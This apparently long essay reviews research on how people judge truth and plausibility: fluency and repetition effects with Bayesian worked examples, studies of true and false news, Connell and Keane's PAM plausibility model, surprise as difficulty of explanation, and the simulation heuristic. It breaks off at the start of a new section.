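How well a cue indicates truth depends on the environment as well as on the cue itself. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes a study in which a crude cue, having heard of a city, worked well. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. German students, many of whom had heard only of San Diego, did better than American students who knew both cities. Foreign newspapers write more about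 big cities, so having heard of a city is a decent sign of its size. The cue fails for Chernobyl, which is famous for its nuclear accident, and people discount the cue when they know why a city is famous.

News coverage is a much worse guide to causes of death. When Lichtenstein and colleagues studied the subject in 1978, stomach cancer killed about five times as many people as homicide, but the media reported far more homicides. A reader who judged by the number of cases she had seen would have wrongly concluded that homicide killed more people.

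### Learning what ease means

Unkelbach (2007, *Reversing the Truth Effect*) proposed that people take ease as a sign of truth because experience has taught them that the two go together. If so, different experience should teach them the opposite. He had people judge easy statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and told them after each answer whether they were right. One group saw the true statements in clear colours and the false ones in faint colours, and the other group saw the reverse. Both groups then judged, without feedback, statements that few people could settle, such as that Methuselah was Noah's grandfather.

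The first group called more of the clear statements true, which is the usual result, while the second group called more of the faint ones true. In a further experiment, Unkelbach trained people with colours and then tested them on statements in plain black print, half of which they had read before the training. People who had learned that clear print went with falsehood judged the repeated statements true less often than the new ones. They seemed to have learned to treat ease in general as a sign of falsehood, including ease that came from repetition.

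Readers of crime novels go through something similar. Unkelbach and Greifeneder point out that a beginner may suspect the obvious culprit until somebody explains that authors plant false clues. She can then use that rule to correct her suspicion. An experienced reader doesn't need the rule, because the obvious culprit already feels innocent to her.

Teaching people that repetition goes with falsehood is harder. Silva and colleagues gave 45 students the reversed training, using colour contrast for some and repetition for others. In the repetition group, students had already read every false training statement, while every true one was new. The training had little effect on how they later judged difficult statements. They still called about 62% of the repeated ones true, compared with about 54% of the new ones. In the contrast group, students called about 46% of the clear statements true and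 about 51% of the faint ones, a small reversal.

In their second experiment, Silva and colleagues trained 47 students with colours only, then varied contrast and repetition together in the test. Reversed training reversed the effect of contrast but not that of repetition. The effect of repetition was larger after reversed training, when students called about 74% of repeated statements and 57% of new ones true. After ordinary training, the figures were 59% and 52%. In Unkelbach's experiment, the lesson about colour may have carried over to repetition only because the test statements did not differ in any other kind of ease.

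Silva and colleagues conclude that a lifetime in which repeated claims were mostly true outweighs a few minutes of training. That fits the learning account, but an inborn tendency to trust the familiar would be just as hard to train away. The training was also weak because, as Scholl and colleagues point out about Unkelbach's method, people may already know the answers to easy statements and so can answer correctly without relying on ease. For example, someone who knows that February isn't the first month of the year has no reason to notice that she has read the sentence before.

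### When ease justifies belief

Even if people learn to trust ease of processing, they may be wrong to do so. Reber and Unkelbach judge this by a standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a mental process that produces enough true beliefs. They set the threshold at better than chance, so ease justifies belief if people who rely on it are right more than half the time.

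Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, shows what this depends on. Write P(true | fluent) for the chance that a claim is true, given that it feels fluent:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

Suppose that 60% of true claims and 40% of false claims feel fluent to a listener, and that half of all the claims she hears are true. Of every 100 claims, 30 true ones and 20 false ones feel fluent, so 60% of the fluent claims are true. Of the 50 claims that don't feel fluent, 20 are true, or 40%.

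The same calculation is simpler with odds. Even odds are 1 to 1, and a probability of 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1. The updated odds that a claim is true are the starting odds multiplied by a ratio. This ratio is how often true claims produce the feeling of ease or difficulty, divided by how often false claims do. Here it is 60/40, or 1.5, for a fluent claim and 40/60, or about 0.67, for a disfluent one. A ratio of 1 means that the feeling is not evidence either way.

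The ratio stays the same in each row of the next table, and only the share of true claims changes.

| Share of claims that are true | Chance that a fluent claim is true | Chance that a disfluent claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 10% | 14% | 7% |

If most of the claims a listener hears are true, she would be mistaken to reject the ones that feel awkward, because 86% of those awkward claims are true. She would be equally mistaken to accept claims that feel easy where most claims are false.

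If falsehoods circulate as widely as truths, so that 60% of both feel fluent, the ratio falls to 1 and a fluent claim is as likely to be true as any other. If falsehoods spread further than truths, so that 60% of false claims and only 40% of true ones feel fluent, the percentages in the table's middle row swap places and a fluent claim has a 40% chance of being true.

Reber and Unkelbach consider only claims that a person has encountered before, and assume that this makes a claim equally fluent whether it is true or false. The two fluency terms in Bayes' rule then cancel, so the chance that a fluent claim is true equals the share of true claims among those the person has encountered. In an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, people called about 60% of repeated statements true. If 90% of the claims people encounter are true, and they call 60% of claims true whether or not they are, they will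 be right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time.

That is better than chance, but someone who called every familiar claim true would be right 90% of the time. The calculation also assumes a ratio of 1, so ease does not help a person tell the true claims they have heard from the false ones. The justification depends entirely on the assumption that most of what people hear is true.

Reber and Unkelbach give several reasons to think ease is a better sign of truth than this. Each fact has one true version and many false ones. They give the height of the Great Pyramid as 138.75 metres, for example, and unless a wrong value catches on, people will meet the right figure more often than any particular wrong one. Speakers also mostly say what they believe. And true claims agree with one another, so a new truth should fit more easily with what a person already knows. In one study they cite, fewer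 than 2% of the statements about cancer were inaccurate, both on Wikipedia and in a database run by the US National Cancer Institute.

Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that nobody has measured directly how many of the claims people meet are true. Encyclopedias are a poor sample because editors correct them, unlike most conversations. A falsehood can take many versions, so people should hear any one of them less often than the truth, but this argument fails once a single wrong version has caught on. For example, people say that a camel's hump stores water far more often than they say it stores fat, so the more familiar claim is false. Reber and Unkelbach name advertising and political campaigns as further exceptions, since these repeat claims to persuade.

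The argument that ease of processing is a good sign of truth is harder to support for opinions. A person who grew up in a monarchy has often heard that monarchy is a good form of government, and so finds the idea easy to process. Unlike a claim about the height of a pyramid, this opinion can't be checked against an outside fact.

One of the paper's reviewers showed that fluency's value as a sign of truth depends heavily on which claims one counts. If only one in a thousand of all possible claims is true, and a third of the true ones but only a thousandth of the false ones feel fluent, then fluency is an excellent cue, raising the chance that a claim is true from 0.1% to 25%. But a fluent claim is still probably false. Reber and Unkelbach reply that people have to judge the claims they actually meet, not all possible claims.

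### Claims too new to have circulated

That reply limits what the argument can cover. Reber and Unkelbach say that a good reason to believe familiar claims is not a good reason to disbelieve new ones, and that their analysis doesn't apply to true claims a person is hearing for the first time. Bayes' rule can cover those claims too if the calculation also includes the chance that the person would have heard the claim by now.

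Suppose somebody tells a woman who has lived in a village for forty years that it has a medieval castle. She has never heard of one, and if it existed she almost certainly would have, so she has good reason to doubt it. Then somebody tells her that builders found a Roman floor there this morning. She has never heard of that either, but she would not have heard of it even if it were true.

To put this in numbers, let *h* be the chance that she would already have heard a claim. It has one value for true claims and another for false ones. When a claim is unfamiliar, the odds that it is true change by this ratio:

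(1 − *h* if true) / (1 − *h* if false)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a person has heard 80% of the true claims that have been around for years and 20% of the false ones. For week-old claims, the figures are 2% and 1%. All claims start with a 50% chance of being true.

| Age of the claim | Ratio if unfamiliar | Chance it is true if unfamiliar | Ratio if familiar | Chance it is true if familiar |
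|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 | 20% | 0.80/0.20 = 4 | 80% |
| One week | 0.98/0.99 = 0.99 | 49.7% | 0.02/0.01 = 2 | 67% |

As both values of *h* approach zero, the ratio for an unfamiliar claim approaches 1. A claim too recent to have circulated is unfamiliar whether it is true or false, so its unfamiliarity is almost no evidence either way. Familiarity can still be informative then, because even a small difference in *h* in favor of true claims doubles the odds in this example.

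The age of the claim matters less than whether it has had a chance to reach the listener. An idea that specialists have discussed for decades may never have reached her, and its strangeness to her is then no more informative than if someone had thought of it last week. If she can't tell whether a claim has had that chance and thinks the two cases equally likely, the ratio is about 0.66, between the values in the two rows, and the chance that the claim is true drops from 50% to 40%.

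Unfamiliarity can be evidence for a claim when somebody is hiding the truth. Reber and Unkelbach note that authoritarian regimes suppress true claims as well as spreading false ones. If people have heard 10% of the true claims on a subject and 60% of the false ones, they are 2.25 times as likely to be unfamiliar with a true claim as with a false one (90% versus 40%).

None of this means that a new claim has an even chance of being true. If one in twenty announcements of a miracle cure holds up, a person should give the next one about a 5% chance, no matter how plausible it feels. Her doubt then comes from the record of such announcements, so it applies equally to a cure with a familiar-sounding name.

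A new claim can also feel difficult because it contradicts something the listener knows, which is a good reason to doubt it. This feels much like the difficulty that comes from unfamiliarity alone, so she has to look for the known fact that the claim contradicts. If she can't find one, the feeling by itself is weak evidence that the claim is false.

Experiments provide little evidence that people heavily penalise claims just for being new. Reber and Unkelbach cite two teams that found some evidence of a penalty, but the penalty was small compared with the advantage that familiar statements have.

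### Whether people adjust to their surroundings

If people use ease of processing to judge truth because it usually works, they should rely on it less where most claims are false. Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) model this formally in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*. In a simplified version of their model, a source with credibility α makes any particular true claim α times as often as any particular false one, so each appearance of a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by α.

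When α is 2, each appearance doubles the odds that a claim is true, so a claim that starts at 50% rises to 67% after one appearance, 80% after two and 89% after three. Each repetition adds less than the one before, as in the experiments. When α is one half, each appearance halves the odds, and the same claim falls to 33%, 20% and 11%. Repetition helps only if the source sometimes makes mistakes, because a single statement from a source that never erred would be enough to establish the claim.

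This arithmetic treats each appearance as a separate choice by the source. If a thousand people copy one post, a reader may see it a thousand times, but she has evidence of only one person's judgment.

To test the model, Orchinik and colleagues showed people a feed of 16 headlines, of which three quarters were true for one group and one quarter for the other. People then rated their belief in 18 headlines, six of them repeats, on a 100-point scale. Repetition raised belief by 2.0 points, and this rise differed by 1.5 points between the two groups. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reports in its abstract that, in a sample of 4,947 people, most of those who saw mainly false headlines showed no effect of repetition, and some believed headlines less after seeing them again. In a second study, which used statements by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, trust in the speaker best predicted how much repetition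 raised belief.

The adjustment happens fast, but the effects are tiny, and Orchinik and colleagues warn that repetition in a laboratory may differ from repetition elsewhere. First reactions seem to adjust as well. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* found that people who had seen mostly true headlines made more and faster errors on false headlines, while people who had seen mostly false headlines made more and faster errors on true ones. Their intuitive answers played the role that the share of true claims plays in Bayes' rule, and the shift partly persisted after they stopped seeing that mix of headlines.

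Children also adjust to unreliable information. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd tested 122 children aged four to seven. The more false statements the children had heard, the more evidence they gathered before accepting a claim on a new subject.

Under Bayes' rule, the prevalence and spread of false claims affect judgments differently. If false claims are common, every claim is less likely to be true, whether familiar or new. If false claims circulate as widely as true ones, familiar claims lose only their advantage over new ones. Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, found both patterns, though not quite under the conditions the rule predicts. People gave lower ratings to unknown trivia, both repeated and new, when it was mixed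 with blatantly false statements than when it was mixed with blatantly true ones. Warning people that half the statements were false lowered their ratings only for repeated trivia, although under Bayes' rule it should also have made them doubt new trivia.

People may also need to notice actual falsehoods before they adjust, since a source with an obvious motive doesn't seem to be enough. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found that repetition raised judged truth whether people were exposed to a little advertising or a lot.

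People also seem to interpret familiarity differently on social media. In *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, Corneille and colleagues found that repetition can make a claim seem more like fake news. They asked 152 people whether each statement had "been previously used as a Fake News on the social media". Participants said yes to 56% of repeated statements and 41% of new ones. A smaller first experiment found 52% and 42%.

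Corneille and colleagues think that people have learned to associate repetition with falsehood on social media. They cite an analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter in which false ones spread further and faster than true ones. But their question covered both whether a statement was fake and whether it had been in circulation, and familiarity is some reason to think that it had. The experiments also don't establish that what people infer from familiarity makes them more accurate, since participants called true statements fake news as often as false ones.

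### Doubting true news

Brashier and Marsh found that people lean slightly towards accepting trivia. With news, however, people lean towards rejecting it. Pfänder and Altay's *Spotting false news and doubting true news* combined 303 results from 67 articles in which 194,438 people in 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. People rated true news as more accurate than false news, with an effect size of 1.12. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a true story will be higher than one of a false story about 79% of the time.

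Pfänder and Altay also found that, on average, people doubt true news slightly more than they believe false news. For example, if people's average rating on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.36 for false stories and 0.60 for true ones, they are 0.36 away from the right answer on the false stories and 0.40 away on the true ones. Across the studies, the difference between the two errors had an effect size of 0.32, but it varied a good deal, and a third of the results didn't show it. Among participants whose individual ratings were available, 59% leaned towards doubt and 35% towards belief.

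People mostly doubted news that went against their politics, where the effect size was 0.58. For news that suited their politics it was −0.20, a slight lean towards belief that could be due to chance. They also doubted headlines shown with a picture more than headlines in plain text, perhaps because those with pictures looked like social media posts. These experiments did not measure fluency, so they can't show whether people were doubting headlines that felt strange to them.

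Doubting too much can be a worse error than believing too much, because most of the news people see is true. Suppose a reader sees 950 true headlines and 50 false ones, and misjudges 30% of each. She rejects 285 true headlines and believes 15 false ones. If she became more suspicious of everything, she would believe fewer false headlines but reject even more true ones.

The tendency to err towards doubt may depend on how researchers choose headlines. Most of the studies took their false stories from fact-checking websites, which tend to pick claims that have already attracted attention. In three papers, with 10,170 American participants, researchers instead collected headlines from news outlets as they were published and had participants and fact-checkers rate them soon afterwards. Participants in those studies were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, and they erred towards belief.

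## Plausibility as ease of causal explanation

A claim can be hard to accept even in clear print and familiar words if the reader can't see how the event it describes could happen, as with the balloon that lands on a pin and melts. Connell and Keane based a theory of plausibility on this difficulty and implemented it as a computer program that rates the plausibility of simple stories.

### What makes a story fit

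Connell and Keane's knowledge-fitting theory divides the judgment of plausibility into two stages. In the first, a person works out what is happening and fills in what the description leaves out. If she hears that a bottle fell off a shelf and smashed, she infers that the fall broke it, because she knows that bottles are often fragile and that shelves are some way off the ground. In the second stage, she assesses how well this filled-in version fits what she knows.

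The fit is better when many separate pieces of knowledge support the inference, which Connell and Keane call corroboration. It is worse when the explanation is long or convoluted (complexity), or when the reader has to assume something the description doesn't mention (conjecture). A bottle that falls off a shelf and smashes needs only a short explanation with nothing invented, but if it melts, the reader has to invent a source of heat. In *PAM*, an early account of their program, Connell and Keane suggest that the bottle might have fallen into a furnace.

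### How the program scores a story

The program, called the Plausibility Analysis Model (PAM), takes a story of two short sentences and rates its plausibility from 0 to 10. One test story is "The pack saw the fox. The hounds growled."

PAM first reduces each sentence to a proposition, meaning an action and the things involved in it. It replaces words with common synonyms and strips their endings, so "The hounds growled" becomes growl(dog), and "The dogs snarled" would too.

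It then looks up each proposition in a knowledge base, which lists several hundred things and actions and the conditions for each action. For one thing to see another, the first must be an animal and the second must be concrete. A pack contains dogs, dogs are animals and a fox is concrete, so the first sentence meets the conditions.

For the second sentence, PAM searches for every reason a dog might growl. The dogs might be growling at the fox because they are hunting it, since dogs are predators and foxes are prey. They might be in pain. They might also be growling at some other creature, but the story doesn't mention one, so PAM marks this explanation as hypothetical. Connell and Keane call each explanation a path. PAM keeps all of them because it represents a group of readers, who would think of different explanations.

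Finally, PAM calculates the rating from three numbers. *P* is the number of paths and measures corroboration. *L* is the average number of conditions in a path and measures complexity. *N* is the number of paths that need no invented creature or object, so a low *N* means a lot of conjecture. Connell and Keane (2005), in *Broadening Plausibility*, give a formula that uses the proportion of hypothetical paths instead of *N*. Rewritten with *N*, it is:

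rating = 10 × [1 − (L / (L + 1)) / (P + N/P)]²

The fraction L / (L + 1) is a penalty for complexity. It is one half when each path has a single condition and rises towards 1 as paths get longer. The formula divides this penalty by P + N/P, so the penalty matters less when there are many paths. As the number of paths grows, the rating approaches 10 in smaller and smaller steps.

Connell and Keane give four versions of a story that begins "The waitress dropped the cup." For the version in which the cup smashed, PAM found 11 paths (P) with an average of 3.6 conditions, and 2 of those paths (N) needed no invented conditions. The penalty is 3.6 / 4.6 = 0.783, and P + N/P is 11 + 2/11 = 11.18. Dividing the penalty by 11.18 gives 0.070. Subtracting that from 1 leaves 0.930, and squaring it and multiplying by 10 gives about 8.65, close to the published 8.7.

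| Second sentence | P | L | N | PAM's rating | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup smashed. | 11 | 3.6 | 2 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| The cup was delicate. | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| The cup glistened. | 2 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| The cup floated. | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The formula can't produce the last rating, 0.0, because with no paths N/P is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. That rating seems to come from a separate rule that a story with no paths gets the lowest score.

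In the formula, conjecture barely lowers the rating when there are many paths, but lowers it a lot when there is only one. If none of the 11 paths for the smashed cup had needed an invented object, the rating would have risen by less than 0.1. A single path with three conditions gets a rating of 3.9 if it needs nothing invented and 0.6 if it does. The small effect with many paths fits poorly with the theory, in which conjecture makes even the best-supported story less plausible.

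### How well the scores match people's ratings

Connell's doctoral thesis, *A Cognitive Theory and Model of Plausibility* (2003), describes the experiments that supplied the human ratings. In the first, 40 students rated stories from 0 (not at all plausible) to 10 (highly plausible). Each opening sentence had four types of continuation. In a causal story, the first event caused the second. In an attributal story, the second sentence only described something from the first. In a temporal story, the second event could have happened without the first. In an unrelated story, the two events had no obvious connection.

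The table shows the average ratings, with continuations of "The dress snagged on a nail" as examples.

| Type of story | Example | People | PAM | PAM's average number of paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The silk ripped. | 7.8 | 8.3 | 10.7 |
| Attributal | The silk was priceless. | 5.5 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Temporal | The silk glittered. | 4.2 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Unrelated | The silk shrank. | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

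PAM ranked the four types in the same order as people did, although it has no built-in rule favoring causes. Causal stories scored highest because PAM found many more paths for them. Across 60 stories, PAM's ratings correlated at 0.776 with people's average ratings, accounting for about 60% of the variation.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks. The four types differ so much that a rule giving every causal story 7.8, every attributal story 5.5 and so on would also correlate well with people's ratings, so the overall figure can't show whether PAM can tell a very plausible causal story from a fairly plausible one. Connell and Keane also chose their formula over other possible ones partly because it matched human judgments well.

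Connell and Keane tested the formula by changing the weight of each number. The four types stayed in the right order as long as the weights were between about 50% and 150% of their original values, so the order does not depend on fine tuning. But conjecture had the least influence of the numbers on PAM's ratings when they expressed it as a proportion of paths, and the most when they expressed it as a number of paths. The analysis therefore can't show whether people care more about having many explanations or about not having to invent anything.

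People's preference for causal stories may also depend on whether they rate both kinds of story. In Connell's second experiment, some people rated only causal stories and others only attributal ones, and the two groups' average ratings were almost the same, at 6.59 and 6.66. In the third, with the same design, the averages were 7.47 and 6.96. Each experiment had only 24 people, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. But people may also judge plausibility partly by comparison, as they seem to when they judge claims with and without photographs.

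### Wording and speed

Connell also tested whether a story seems more plausible when its words usually appear in similar contexts, which would be an effect of fluent wording. For example, a program that compares the contexts in which words occur showed that "growled" is more closely associated with packs and foxes than "snarled" is. People rated stories with closely associated words nearly the same (6.61) as stories with less closely associated words (6.64). In the third experiment, they saw both versions side by side and rated the closely associated one slightly lower (7.08 against 7.34), but the difference was not consistent across stories.

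The early version of PAM nonetheless included a term for how much the contexts of the two sentences overlapped. The term raised the model's correlation with people's ratings only from 0.779 to 0.788, and Connell and Keane later dropped it.

Wording did affect how quickly people decided whether a story was plausible. They took 2.1 seconds to judge causal stories with less closely associated words and 2.3 seconds to judge those with closely associated words. Connell suggests that words from different contexts bring more background knowledge to mind, which makes the connection easier to find.

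People also took longer to judge causal stories than attributal ones, which took them 1.7 to 1.9 seconds. Yet in the first experiment, they rated the causal stories as much more plausible. If people judged plausibility directly from processing speed, they should have rated the attributal stories higher. In the knowledge-fitting theory, plausibility depends on whether people find an explanation and how good it is, and finding a good one can take time.

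### What the score leaves out

Connell and Keane wrote PAM's knowledge base by hand. They defined each word "blind", without looking at the test stories, and didn't adjust the definitions afterwards to improve the fit. This is a sensible precaution, but they still had to choose how many reasons to include for an event such as a dog growling. If the entry for pain had distinguished a sore paw from a toothache, PAM would have found more paths and given a higher rating, though nobody would find the story more plausible. Connell and Keane also ran PAM on new stories, such as one in which water wets a table and the table shines, which scored 6.9. They judged these ratings by their own intuition.

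The ratings are also group averages. A single person who hears that a dropped cup smashed won't think of 11 explanations, though 40 people might between them. PAM can't show why one listener finds a story plausible and another doesn't unless someone writes a separate knowledge base for each listener.

PAM treats all paths as equally likely. A path that works nearly every time, such as a cup breaking because it hit a hard floor, counts the same as one that would work once in a million times, as long as the second has the same number of conditions and needs nothing invented. A story with one excellent explanation can't score above 5.6, but a story with many poor ones can score 8 or 9.

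The formula also penalizes long explanations much less than probability would require. Suppose a story has three paths that need nothing invented. If each path has 5 conditions, the formula gives 6.3, and if each has 10, it gives 6.0. But if each condition has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that a path works drops from 59% to 35%. People may be this tolerant of long explanations, since a coherent story can seem plausible however many steps it has. If so, plausibility is a poor guide to the probability of anything that depends on a long chain of events.

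In the thesis, Connell mentions an unpublished study in which people rated how probable the stories were instead of how plausible. Their ratings did not separate the four types in the same way. People seem to treat the two questions differently, but the evidence is weak because the result is unpublished and reported without figures.

### Asking people for the missing link

People may find a story implausible simply because they haven't tried to explain it. Connell tested this in *Making the Implausible Plausible* with 20 strange stories, made by shuffling the halves of ordinary causal ones. In one, a teacher misspelled a word and a vase smashed.

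The experiment had 36 students in three groups. The first group only said whether each story was plausible. Before answering, the second group wrote down how much time passed between the two events, and the third wrote down why the second event happened. In a further experiment, another 36 students did the same tasks but rated plausibility from 0 to 10.

| What students did first | Stories accepted as plausible | Average rating |
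|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 3.5 |
| Said how long after | 42% | 5.0 |
| Said why | 65% | 5.2 |

Students in the third group seldom had trouble finding a cause. They suggested that the teacher had bumped into the vase when stepping back from the board, or had smashed it in a temper, or that a pupil had knocked it over in a hurry to correct the mistake. The first group could have given the same explanations. Connell calls the failure to look for them "cognitive laziness", and argues that people who see no immediate connection between two events usually dismiss the story without looking for one.

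Stories with explanations that students invented averaged only 5.2 for plausibility, compared with 7.8 for ordinary causal stories in the earlier experiment. This fits the theory, since a vase that smashes because of a spelling mistake still needs a more roundabout explanation than one that a cat knocks over.

The result for timing is harder to explain, because a time is not a cause. Asking when the vase smashed still raised the average rating almost as much as asking why. Perhaps students thought of a cause in order to give a time. But both questions also presuppose that the vase smashed, and students may have rated the story higher for that reason. A group that answered an unrelated question about each story would have helped separate these possibilities.

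Connell defends cognitive laziness because it is safer to reject a story that later proves true than to accept one that proves false. This is reasonable for most excuses and rumours, where a wrong rejection does little harm, but not for warnings, because rejecting a true warning can do far more harm than checking a false one.

### Surprise as difficulty of explanation

People can reject an implausible claim, but they have to explain an odd event that has plainly happened. Foster and Keane (2013), in *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do*, propose that surprise is a person's sense of how much mental work the explanation takes. They imagine someone coming home to find the walls a different colour. If she had hired decorators, she would not be surprised. If her friends had been smirking for weeks, she might suspect a prank and be a little surprised. If she had neither explanation, she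 would be astonished.

Forty students read nine short stories and rated how surprising each ending was, from 1 (not surprised) to 7 (very surprised). In one story, Rebecca goes for a swim, dries herself and notices that her skin has turned red or, in another version, turquoise. Endings like the red skin, for which people have ready explanations, averaged 3.92, while endings like the turquoise skin averaged 5.73.

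Before rating each ending, half of the students wrote down the first explanation they could think of, and the other half answered simple questions about the story. Those who wrote an explanation were less surprised, averaging 4.40 against 5.27 for the other group.

Foster and Keane, in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, report eight further experiments. In one story from the second, Louise puts €200 in her wallet, goes shopping and finds that the wallet is gone. In another, Bob marches into his boss's office in a rage after months of wanting to quit, and hugs him. Some students read an extra sentence that partly explained the ending, saying that Louise's handbag had been open or that Bob had been offered a promotion. The rest read an extra sentence that explained nothing.

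| Kind of story | No partial explanation | Partial explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Like Louise's lost wallet | 3.39 | 2.23 |
| Like Bob's hug | 5.42 | 3.58 |

A partial explanation reduced surprise for both kinds of story, and reduced it more for the kind that was harder to explain. It also made people think of fewer alternatives. When the story didn't mention an open handbag, 35% of people suggested that Louise had dropped the wallet before putting it in her bag, but nobody suggested this when the story did mention it, even though Foster and Keane had asked for alternatives. An explanation can therefore make an event seem less strange while making people less likely to think of other explanations that may be just as good.

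The main rival theory is that people are surprised by events they consider improbable. Maguire and colleagues tested this on the same kind of story by asking one group how surprising each ending was and another group how probable it was. Endings that seemed less probable were more surprising, with a correlation of −0.52. Foster and Keane object that people may have based their probability estimates on how surprising the ending felt, but the objection is weakened by the fact that different people rated surprise.

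*What Makes Something Surprising?* gives a better reason to doubt that improbability is enough to cause surprise. It uses the example of its own abstract, which is exactly 190 words long. Readers had no reason to expect that number, yet it doesn't surprise them. Foster and Keane could reply that a word count of 190 doesn't conflict with anything readers know, so they never look for an explanation.

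The evidence that surprise rises with mental effort is incomplete, however. Students took about a second longer to rate their surprise at stories like Bob's than at stories like Louise's, as the theory predicts. But the partial explanations lowered surprise without reliably shortening rating times. Rating time is a rough measure of effort, and with 40 students the experiment could have missed a real difference.

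### Plausibility in learning science

Science teachers often have to persuade students of explanations that seem implausible at first. Lombardi, Nussbaum and Sinatra argue that whether students change their minds depends partly on how plausible they find the new explanation compared with their current one. A student can understand an explanation, and even repeat it in an exam, without finding it plausible enough to replace her own.

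In their account, students often first judge plausibility with little thought, but they can revise that judgment if they deliberately weigh the evidence for each explanation. Their account also includes the credibility of the person offering the explanation, which PAM leaves out. A student who can't yet see how something could happen may still find it plausible because her teacher, who knows more, says it does.

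This helps when an explanation depends on a step the student has never learned. For example, a student who doesn't know that fluid pumped deep underground can make a fault slip will find no connection between waste water and earthquakes in Oklahoma. More imagination, which might have helped the students with the broken vase, wouldn't help her, because she couldn't work out the missing fact just by thinking.

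### No known route and no possible route

PAM would treat the earthquake like an impossible event if its knowledge base contained nothing about faults. Given "The company pumped waste water underground. The town shook," it would find no path between the events and rate the story 0.0. It would give the same rating to "The company pumped waste water underground. The town floated." The first story gets this rating only because the knowledge base lacks a connecting fact, but a town's weight is a good reason to think that the events in the second can't be connected.

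Computer scientists call this way of reasoning the closed-world assumption, in which a program treats anything it can't derive from its database as false. The assumption works for a railway timetable, which lists every train, and fairly well for dropped cups, because adults know nearly everything relevant about them. If they can't think of a way for a falling cup to float in midair, there probably isn't one.

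Failing to think of a causal route for a claim, like never having heard the claim before, is strong evidence against it only if the listener would probably have thought of one if the claim were true. As an invented example, suppose a listener can think of a route for 90% of true stories about kitchens and 10% of false ones. If a kitchen story has an even chance of being true and she can't think of a route, the odds that it is true are multiplied by 0.10/0.90, and its probability drops from 50% to 10%. Now suppose she knows little about geology and can think of a route for 10% of true stories and 5% of false ones. Failing to think of a route then multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.95, and the probability drops only from 50% to 49%.

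The two failures may feel the same to her, since in both cases she looks for an explanation and finds none. Connell's experiments couldn't separate them either, because the scale ran from "not at all plausible" to "completely plausible", with no option for people who couldn't tell.

Foster and Keane mention in a footnote that a person with no knowledge about a scenario may be a special case. They describe an example from the education researcher Adler in which two friends are watching American football and a player punts on third down, which is unusual. The friend who knows the game is surprised, but the other isn't until her friend explains why she should be. She couldn't have explained the punt, but she had no expectations for it to violate. An odd event can therefore seem ordinary to someone who knows nothing about the subject. Someone who knows a little can find a true claim absurd, because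 they know enough to form expectations but not enough to see how the thing could happen.

A program could distinguish the two cases by recording, whenever a path fails, whether a known fact blocked it or the knowledge base had no relevant entry. It could then report "ruled out" for the town that floats and "don't know" for the town that shakes.

The woman who laughed at the claim about AI takeover may have done so because she didn't think of a way it could happen. If so, her laugh mostly reflects how much she knows about AI, and it would be strong evidence against the claim only if she knew AI about as well as she knows her kitchen. She may instead have thought that engineers would switch the computers off. That is a specific reason the takeover would fail, and she can check whether it is true.

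## How imagining an outcome changes its judged likelihood

People often dismiss a claim by saying "I can't see how that would happen". They have tried to picture events that would lead to the outcome and found it difficult or impossible. In studies since the 1970s, psychologists have found that asking people to picture such events changes how likely they think the outcome is, although it gives them no new facts.

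### The simulation heuristic

In *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981; published as a book chapter in 1982), Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people answer many questions about events by running something like a computer simulation in their heads. For example, to judge the chance that the United States would send troops to secure the Saudi oilfields within ten years, a person starts from the world as she believes it to be and looks for a path to an invasion. She then treats the ease of reaching that outcome as a measure of how strongly the real world tends toward it.

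The same shortcut seems to affect how people feel about events that have already happened. Kahneman and Tversky described two travellers who share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after both flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Both expected to miss their planes and both did, yet 96% of students thought the second man would be more upset, probably because he can easily imagine arriving five minutes earlier.

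To find out what makes an alternative easy to imagine, they told students about Mr Jones, who was killed when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car at a junction, and asked them to complete the family's thought "If only...". In one version, Jones had left work at his regular time but taken an unusual route along the shore. In their answers, 33 students imagined a different route and 2 imagined a different time. In the other version, he had left early and driven his usual way, and 8 students imagined a different route while 16 imagined a different time. Nobody suggested that he might have reached the junction two or three seconds sooner, although that would have saved him.

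Kahneman and Tversky call a change "downhill" if it replaces something surprising with something normal, and "uphill" if it introduces something unlikely. People mostly made downhill changes. They also tended to change whatever they were focusing on. When students answered as the teenager's relatives, 68% removed him from the scene, usually by keeping the keys out of his reach, compared with 28% when they answered as the Jones family.

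Kahneman and Tversky hypothesized that an outcome seems likely when people can imagine reaching it by a series of normal steps, and unlikely when every path they imagine needs a coincidence. They said that research on this was lacking.

### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

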